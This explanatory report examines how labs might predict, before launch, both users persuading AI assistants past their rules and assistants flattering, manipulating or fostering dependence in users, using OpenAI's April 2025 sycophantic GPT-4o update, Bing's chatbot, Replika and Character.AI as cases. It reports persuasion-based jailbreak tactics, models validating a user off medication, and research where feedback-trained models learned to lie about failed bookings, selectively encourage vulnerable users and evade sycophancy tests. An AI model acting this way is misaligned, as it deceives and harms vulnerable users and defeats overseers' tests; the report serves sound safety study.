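# Predicting Before Launch How Users Will Manipulate AI Assistants or Be Manipulated by Them

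## What would a lab have to predict before it launches an assistant?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system that answers the public in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The companies that develop these models, usually called labs, update them every few months and test each new version before release. Much of the testing measures what the model knows and can do. Influence between users and assistants is harder to test. Users sometimes talk an assistant out of its rules, and assistants sometimes flatter users, steer them or make them dependent. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so a lab that misjudges either kind of influence can affect a very large number of people.

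Manipulating a model takes no technical skill. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes an experiment in which Lennart Meincke and colleagues ran 126,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for help that the models should refuse, with and without a persuasion tactic such as an appeal to authority or to what everyone else does. The models complied 35.3% of the time without a tactic and 51.3% of the time with one. In one experiment, a hint of family closeness raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

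On how assistants influence users, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day. One version agreed with users and supported their views, while another stayed neutral. People with the agreeable version became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. These differences are small, and the researchers found no drop in the time participants spent with other people.

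### Manipulation, flattery and dependence

People use "manipulation" loosely, but a lab needs something it can measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. An assistant that talks a user out of a bad loan by working through the interest payments is persuading rationally. If it does so by inventing a story about a ruined borrower, it is manipulating the user, even though the user ends up better off.

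Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the manipulation itself, so by their definition it always occurs. Outcome harm occurs only if the person acts differently as a result and suffers for it. They measure process harm by propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by efficacy, which is how far those tactics change what people believe or do. In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

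When a user manipulates a model, "manipulation" describes the user's tactics and implies nothing about whether the model has a mind. If the tactics get the model to give help that its rules forbid, the result is a jailbreak.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user even when that is inaccurate or bad for the user. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers have tested for it in different ways. Some check whether the model agrees with false statements, others whether it supports the user's conduct in a quarrel or the user's politics, and others whether it fails to question how the user frames a problem. A model might do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so if a lab says only that it has tested for sycophancy, readers can't tell which of these behaviors its model avoids.

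Users are dependent when they cope badly without the assistant or let it replace other people. OpenAI's category "emotional reliance" instead covers model outputs that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists emotional reliance in a table of disallowed content, along with harassment and extremism. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests at launch.) The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976. These scores are the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard in deliberately difficult test conversations, so they don't measure how users fared.

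Most tests measure what the model writes, but dependence has to be measured in people. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists questionnaires that psychologists and computer scientists have developed to do this, including scales for compulsive use of chatbots and unhealthy emotional attachment to them. Researchers could instead have a model estimate a person's state from their messages, but Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations that hold only in a particular context, unless researchers validate them properly.

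Even a very large set of real conversations does not remove the problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They rated the potential for such harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or did next.

### From finished model to full release

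OpenAI described its sequence of checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. The sequence begins with offline evaluations, which test the model on stored or artificial conversations without live users. These cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The lab can compare the old and new models directly because both receive the same inputs, but it has to guess how the new model will behave in situations outside the test set.

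Staff then talk with the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". An experienced tester can notice an odd tone that nobody thought to write a test for. But the tester cannot put a number on the observation, so it is easy to overrule.

Safety evaluations determine whether the model meets a minimum standard. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, the evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

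For its most capable models and for risky new products, OpenAI also uses red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model fail. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible and shows one way to cause it. It does not measure how many ordinary users will do the same, because red teamers' skills and aims are not typical.

Live users first encounter the new model in an A/B test, in which a small number receive it while the rest keep the old one. The lab compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. This is the first evidence from people using the model for their own purposes, but it covers only what the chosen metrics record during the trial. After launch, the lab monitors all traffic and can finally estimate a behaviour's prevalence (how often it occurs in ordinary use), but by then users have already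 encountered it.

### Four levels of prediction

A forecast can be right at one level of detail without covering the next. The table separates four levels, with an invented forecast for each direction of influence.

| Level | A user persuades the model | The model affects the user |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Users will get forbidden help by posing as a relative in need | The model will praise plans that deserve criticism |
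| Direction | This will work less often than on the previous model | The new model will do this more than the previous one |
| Rate | It will succeed in 2 of every 100,000 conversations | It will happen in 3 of every 1,000 replies to requests for advice |
| Circumstances | Mostly with users who have already met a refusal, after ten or more turns | Mostly with people who write every day about a relationship, from the third week on |

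The levels are useful for different decisions. Knowing the kind of failure is enough to write a test for it. Knowing the direction helps a lab choose between two versions of a model. Direction is also relatively easy to establish, because an unrealistic test may still rank two models correctly if it is unrealistic for both in the same way. Many published claims are about direction. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, and Meincke's group found newer models harder to persuade than the older ones it had tested in 2025.

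To judge whether a harm is tolerable, a lab needs to know how often it will occur, and tests made of hard cases cannot show that. OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary traffic because it picks test conversations that are highly likely to draw a bad reply. For example, it estimated that 0.03% of messages indicate heightened emotional attachment, and GPT-5 failed on about 3% of the hard conversations on that theme. These figures would imply roughly one bad reply in 100,000 messages only if GPT-5 failed about as often on typical conversations on that theme, and its failure rate on those could be quite different.

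Circumstances matter most for protection, because a lab that knows which users are at risk, and when, can focus its safeguards there. Some of these circumstances are already known in aggregate. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for harm was concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and was higher when users showed signs of vulnerability. OpenAI says its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations.

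### Why fixed questions are easier

A test of influence, unlike a mathematics test, has no fixed question or known answer, and its result depends on who is talking to the model. This argument goes back to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which divided safety testing into three layers: the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on society. Whether a model's false statement misleads anyone, for example, depends on who reads it, why, and in what setting. The paper surveyed the tests available at the time and found few that examined the interaction between person and system.

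Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that most tests score one reply to one prompt, treat all users as the same, and evaluate the text without measuring its effect on the person.

A lab would have to predict whole conversations rather than single replies, because the user and the model adapt to each other. A user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, and a model picks up the user's vocabulary and adjusts to signs of who the user is. Each reply then influences the next. If a user had only ten possible moves at each turn, ten turns would allow ten billion different conversations, while a stored test set holds a few thousand at most, with the user's turns written in advance. Some failures appear only after several turns. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that models' expressions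 of selfhood, emotion or relationship become more common as a conversation proceeds. Other failures consist of repetition, as when an assistant reassures someone forty times and each reassurance looks harmless by itself. Manipulation also depends on the person it targets, since an attempt succeeds only if that person changes their mind. Akbulut and colleagues call it "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning that it takes a pair.

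Labs collect ratings from the same users their assistant may be influencing. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research finding that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially harmful conversations more thumbs-up than average. User approval in a live trial is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

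Some effects also take time to appear. In the three-week experiment, participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant from session to session, even though the researchers erased the chat history after each conversation. The change must therefore have taken place in the participants, and no test of the model alone could have found it. OpenAI describes recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge". Frequent updates add to the difficulty. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so a twelve-week study of the kind Mitchell and colleagues describe would still be running when the model it was testing was replaced.

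Ibrahim and colleagues note that once an experiment with people has shown that a pattern in the text leads to a certain effect, a lab can test for the pattern alone, quickly and cheaply. This is only a partial solution, because someone must already have done the experiment, and the link must hold for the next model and its users.

Rare events are also hard to detect in a small trial. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. That is 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite, but a random trial group of 500 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

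A lab that counts messages instead of people still needs a large sample. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each message, the lab must sample about 3/p messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a rate of 0.03%, that is 10,000 messages. Detecting a change takes far more. To detect a rise of one fifth, from 0.03% to 0.036%, with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the lab needs about 1.4 million messages from each model, and more if many of them come from the same people.

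A lab must also recognise the cases when they occur. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector caught every message that showed heightened attachment and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others. In a million messages, it would find 300 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Human judgment does not resolve the problem either, since clinicians who rated the model's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

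## Why did OpenAI's tests miss the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version, and it completed the rollout the next day. The company expected a fairly subtle change and published only sparse release notes. Users noticed immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, to which ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

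Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more worrying exchange. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

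### How user feedback changed the training

OpenAI makes an update by training an existing model further. It first shows the model examples of good replies, and then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure such things as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In the simplest arrangement, the total is a weighted sum:

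R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal's rating of the reply, and each w is the weight the developer gives that signal. OpenAI has not published its formula or weights, but it says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. The update also included other changes, such as fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

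Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.7 and a flattering reply at 0.5, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings carry 15% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.67 to 0.55. It still does at 30%, by 0.64 to 0.59, but at 45% the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.61. If three changes each shift 15% of the weight to user ratings, a developer who tests them one at a time will see the candid reply score higher every time, but will get a flattering model after combining them. The real changes were more varied, since memory and fresher data are not reward signals, but a tipping point of this kind would fit OpenAI's description.

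How much each change contributed is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which staff found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law also cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If he is right, part of the problem came from outside the trained model, and a test run without the system message would have missed that part.

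### What each check reported

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Those safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, not with people who want to hear that a bad plan is good. The offline evaluations also "generally looked good", including the ones that tested behaviour. OpenAI mentions no red teaming in its account of the April update.

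The next evidence came from the A/B tests, where one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate of return had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

Only the hands-on testers raised doubts. OpenAI wrote that some of them felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Times investigation describes a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member said the team objected to HH, which was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

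The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". They may have discussed it on Slack without entering it in the formal test results. The difference still matters, because a team that identifies excessive validation in a particular version has predicted the kind of failure and its direction, which a tester who only finds the model's tone odd has not. The internal messages that could settle the question are not public. Georgetown Law lists them among the records it would like to see. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that New York's attorney general has demanded documents from OpenAI on a range of subjects, including sycophancy. Eight states are also suing the company, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's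 impact on children* (2026), and lawsuits may bring out more.

No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a model's tendency to echo the user, but their work was not yet part of the checks before release. The gap was odd because OpenAI had written in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic and should act as a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI released the model after good scores and a successful trial, despite the testers' unease.

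### Why a trial of liking cannot detect flattery

A trial result helps a lab choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one of them. Users tend to like a model more when it has become more helpful or more flattering. Suppose a lab considers these two explanations equally likely before the trial, and expects a new version to win 80% of the time in either case. If the new version wins, the two explanations are still equally likely. If flattery raises ratings more than a real improvement does, an unusually good result should make the lab suspect flattery more.

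Another weakness of OpenAI's trial was that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the company had used to help train the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably earn more of them, even if it does so by flattering users. The ratings could therefore confirm that the training had worked, but they weren't independent evidence that users were better off. The rate at which users return each day is just as ambiguous, because people come back to an assistant that flatters them as well as to one that solves their problems.

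The problem was what OpenAI measured, so a larger trial would not have helped. The person who asked about soggy cereal knew the idea was bad and could therefore tell that the praise was false. People in a trial mostly ask about things they don't know or plans they care about, so they can't check the praise in this way. A lab can add this check by asking about plans it has made bad on purpose, or by having people with no stake in the plan judge the reply.

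Following users for longer might also have helped distinguish the two explanations, if users tire of praise or discover that it misled them. OpenAI blamed its error on paying too much attention to short-term feedback, and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That would help with users who eventually feel let down, but not with those who remain pleased. Some of the people in the Times investigation came back to ChatGPT every day, for many hours, while their mental health got worse.

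### What earlier research had predicted

Researchers had described the mechanism well before April 2025. The most direct study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five commented more warmly on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when users said they liked the text. When its answers to factual questions were met with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2.

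The researchers then looked for the cause in the human judgments that developers use for training. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a set that Anthropic had collected, in which people had marked the reply they preferred. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice:

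P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which reply shows more of the feature. Each α is the feature's estimated influence, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it. A single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though truthfulness also helped. Even an advantage of 56 to 44 can matter, because reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly.

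A further experiment tested the preference model for Claude 2, a program trained to predict which reply people (and, for some judgments, an AI) would prefer. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers had it compare a convincing reply that agreed with the user and a truthful one that corrected the user. The model favoured the sycophantic reply over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured the truthful reply when the correction came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic one 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, whereas a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up is judging replies to their own beliefs and probably has more reason to like agreement.

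The study was a sound basis for predicting the kind of failure, since a model trained on what people prefer may learn to agree with them. It was a weaker basis for predicting whether training would increase or reduce sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but two of the three forms the researchers measured decreased when they generated up to 32 replies and used the preference model to choose the best. OpenAI could not have used the paper to predict whether a particular combination of signals would make GPT-4o worse, or how often users would encounter the problem.

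Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so preference training could not be the only source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models at successive stages of training and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, abandoning a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to continue text, but present in every model with further training. This supports the view that assistants learn to back down during the later stages of training, which OpenAI repeats for each update.

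About five months before the April release, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down, then repeated the process.

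The experiments covered four settings. In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted approval for drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked for advice, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices. It also learned to agree with political views, even extreme ones. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the Llama model.

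In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Countermeasures helped only partly. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them.

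This forecast was closer to the events of April than that of Sharma and colleagues. It identified the feedback OpenAI would add, the direction in which that feedback would push the model and, roughly, the circumstances, since the users at risk were those who reward harmful support. It could not provide a rate, because the researchers had chosen the 2% themselves and written the rules by which the simulated users gave ratings. They also trained far more heavily on user feedback than OpenAI, which used it as one signal among many. The April model flattered users in general, which is why they could expose it within two days. If it had flattered only 2% of them, the public reaction would probably have been slower and weaker.

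### Would a sycophancy test have caught it?

Steven Adler (2025), who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should certainly have tested for sycophancy, and he asked what such tests would have shown. They would probably have worked, because the lab only needed to learn whether the update made the model more or less sycophantic, the change was large, and members of the public found it with simple questions. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of sycophancy questions that OpenAI could have used, one from Anthropic and one from the study by Sharma and colleagues. An outside developer, Tim Duffy, had built another test, syco-bench, by the time VentureBeat covered the rollback.

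Williams and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on the other side. They ran two sycophancy tests from the 2023 study on the models they had made manipulative. The scores often did not change, even when the model was trained on ratings from users who all rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the scores were no different from the original model's. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples to the training improved the scores, but the model still encouraged drug use, which a lab relying on those scores would have missed.

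Sycophancy covers several behaviours, so a test for one can miss another. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways researchers measure it, none of which checked whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed forms of sycophancy in 948 situations that put social pressure on a model. The replies looked so alike that a program reading only the text identified the form correctly just 57.8% of the time. However, the three forms were clearly distinct inside the model, and different inputs triggered each most strongly.

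The choice of questions would have determined whether a test caught the flattery in the April update. A test of whether the model abandons a correct answer about rice production might have shown no change. Asking for comments on the user's own work, as the 2023 question set did, would have come much closer to revealing the problem. But that set did not cover users who say they have stopped their medication, or who are angry and want encouragement to act.

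OpenAI would also have needed a baseline for the score. The version it restored on 28 April, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Altman counted it among the "last couple of" updates that he said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In March, he and other leaders had already received messages from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Comparing HH with GG would have measured only the latest increase. If each update adds a little flattery and the lab always compares it with the previous one, the total can grow large without any single comparison looking alarming.

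Outsiders cannot settle the question by testing the withdrawn model, because the most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers to developers dates from November 2024 (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, wrote that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it left ChatGPT in February 2026. But the April version had been gone for more than nine months by then, so the ranking cannot show how that version would have scored. On the available evidence, a test that asked for opinions on bad plans and risky decisions, and compared the results with those of several earlier versions, would very probably have detected the change. An existing test chosen only because it had "sycophancy" in its name might well have missed it.

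OpenAI has promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, but it also wrote that its "evals won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. This is a weak defence of the April release, because the Model Spec prohibited the behaviour, published research had explained how training could produce it, and the company's own testers had sensed that something was wrong. The argument is stronger for more detailed predictions. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and it could not have predicted from the research available in April 2025 how many of them would receive harmful encouragement, or in which conversations.

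## Which other failures were foreseen, and in how much detail?

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Within days they published conversations in which it insulted them or insisted that the year was still 2022. In the best-known conversation, which lasted about two hours, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

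Microsoft had received warnings of this kind of failure. In November 2022 someone in India, where the company was testing an earlier version called Sydney, complained on its support forum that the chatbot was rude and misbehaving. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had also warned Microsoft that it would take time to reduce inaccurate and bizarre replies. Neither warning is known to have identified the conditions that would cause such replies.

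Microsoft found those conditions within about a week. In a blog post of 15 February, it wrote that Bing could become repetitive or slip into an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Its explanation was that a long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model tends to reflect the user's tone. The company also acknowledged that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for social entertainment. A developer who expects search queries has little reason to test a two-hour conversation about feelings. Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings on Bing's answers were thumbs-up, but ratings of single answers are weak evidence of how a long conversation will go.

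Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and noted that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Real use had therefore revealed the circumstances of the failure and roughly how many people could encounter it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That goes too far, since a patient tester could have held the same two-hour conversation before launch, though the tester could not have measured how common long conversations would be among users.

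### Replika and Character.AI

Replika, an app from the company Luka, gives each user an AI companion that can act as a friend or romantic partner. In December 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published an analysis of 582 Reddit posts by Replika users from between 2017 and 2021. Some users had become emotionally dependent on the companion, and some felt obliged to look after its supposed needs.

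In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Luka removed erotic role play from the app that month. Many users wrote that their companion's personality had vanished, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Eugenia Kuyda, who ran Luka, acknowledged that the abrupt change had hurt many people and let users who had joined before 1 February return to the old version. The reversal within two months suggests that Luka had underestimated the reaction. The Italian authority fined the company €5 million in 2025 for breaching data protection law.

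Readers of Laestadius and colleagues could have inferred that a sudden change would distress some users. But they studied dependence itself and could not estimate how many people would grieve over a particular update. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied the reaction afterwards and found that users mourned when they felt the companion's identity had changed. This gave the next company that planned to withdraw a model a much clearer idea of when users grieve.

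Character.AI lets users talk with thousands of invented characters, most of them written by other users. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had helped build LaMDA, a conversational model at Google, and co-wrote the 2022 paper on it. The paper warned that people might attribute a personality to such systems and that this could lead to deception or manipulation, even if no one intended it. The founders had therefore forecast this kind of harm before they opened Character.AI to the public later that year, but the paper made no forecast about teenagers in long romantic role play.

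Character.AI seems to have made no detailed forecast of how people would use it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, writes that the founders openly said users should determine their own use cases. This is a reasonable way to find uses for a new product, but it also leaves users to discover the product's problems.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that extensive and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots led her 14-year-old son to die by suicide. More families sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed. In late November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. Harrison Dupré reports that it settled the families' cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. The cases therefore ended without a trial to determine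 whether the chatbots caused the deaths or what the company had foreseen.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The lawsuits were only part of the reason; Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. The company named the winning bidder for the platform on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and the platform will keep operating under its new owner. The sale still needs court approval, and hearings are scheduled for 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

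### The warning in the GPT-4o system card

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, includes a section on emotional reliance. During early testing, OpenAI had seen people write to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." The company judged these cases benign but wanted to know what such bonds might lead to over a longer period.

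In the same section, OpenAI wrote that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for other people, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. A human-sounding voice might make people trust the model too much. A model that remembers details about a user and completes tasks for them could also create "over-reliance and dependence". On dependence, OpenAI cited a 2023 paper by Iryna Pentina and colleagues on whether engagement with chatbots leads to psychological dependence.

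This was a good forecast of the kind of harm and, because it connected the risk to voice and memory, partly of its direction. It was less useful about the circumstances. OpenAI wrote that more diverse users and further studies would help it define the risk more concretely, which in effect meant learning after release. More than 100 outside red teamers had tested versions of the model between March and late June 2024, and their assignment included the risks of treating it as human. But testers who knew their assignment would end in June were in a different position from someone who talks to ChatGPT every night for a year.

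The timing also weakens the forecast. The system card dealt mainly with the new voice mode, and the text version of GPT-4o was already in public use, so for text users the warning came after launch. OpenAI gave no score for emotional reliance and said only that it would study the subject further. When it launched GPT-5 a year later, it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. In October 2025, more than 14 months after the warning, it published its first estimate of how many users showed heightened attachment.

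A psychiatrist outside the company, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, had been more specific about who was at risk. In August 2023, nine months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, he published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that asked whether chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that the conversations feel so real that users easily get the impression they are talking to a person, even though they know they aren't, and that this contradiction could feed delusions. He offered this mechanism and some invented examples, but had no cases to report.

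### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the complaint, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

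On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For instance, ChatGPT might at first refer a person to a crisis line but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time". Two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had reported trouble in long sessions with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft described confusion and an odd tone rather than failing safeguards, but its report was reason enough to run every important safety test at the hundredth message as well as the first.

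Many more cases followed. California courts have coordinated many of them in one proceeding, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December 2026. They include the case of a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who don't yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

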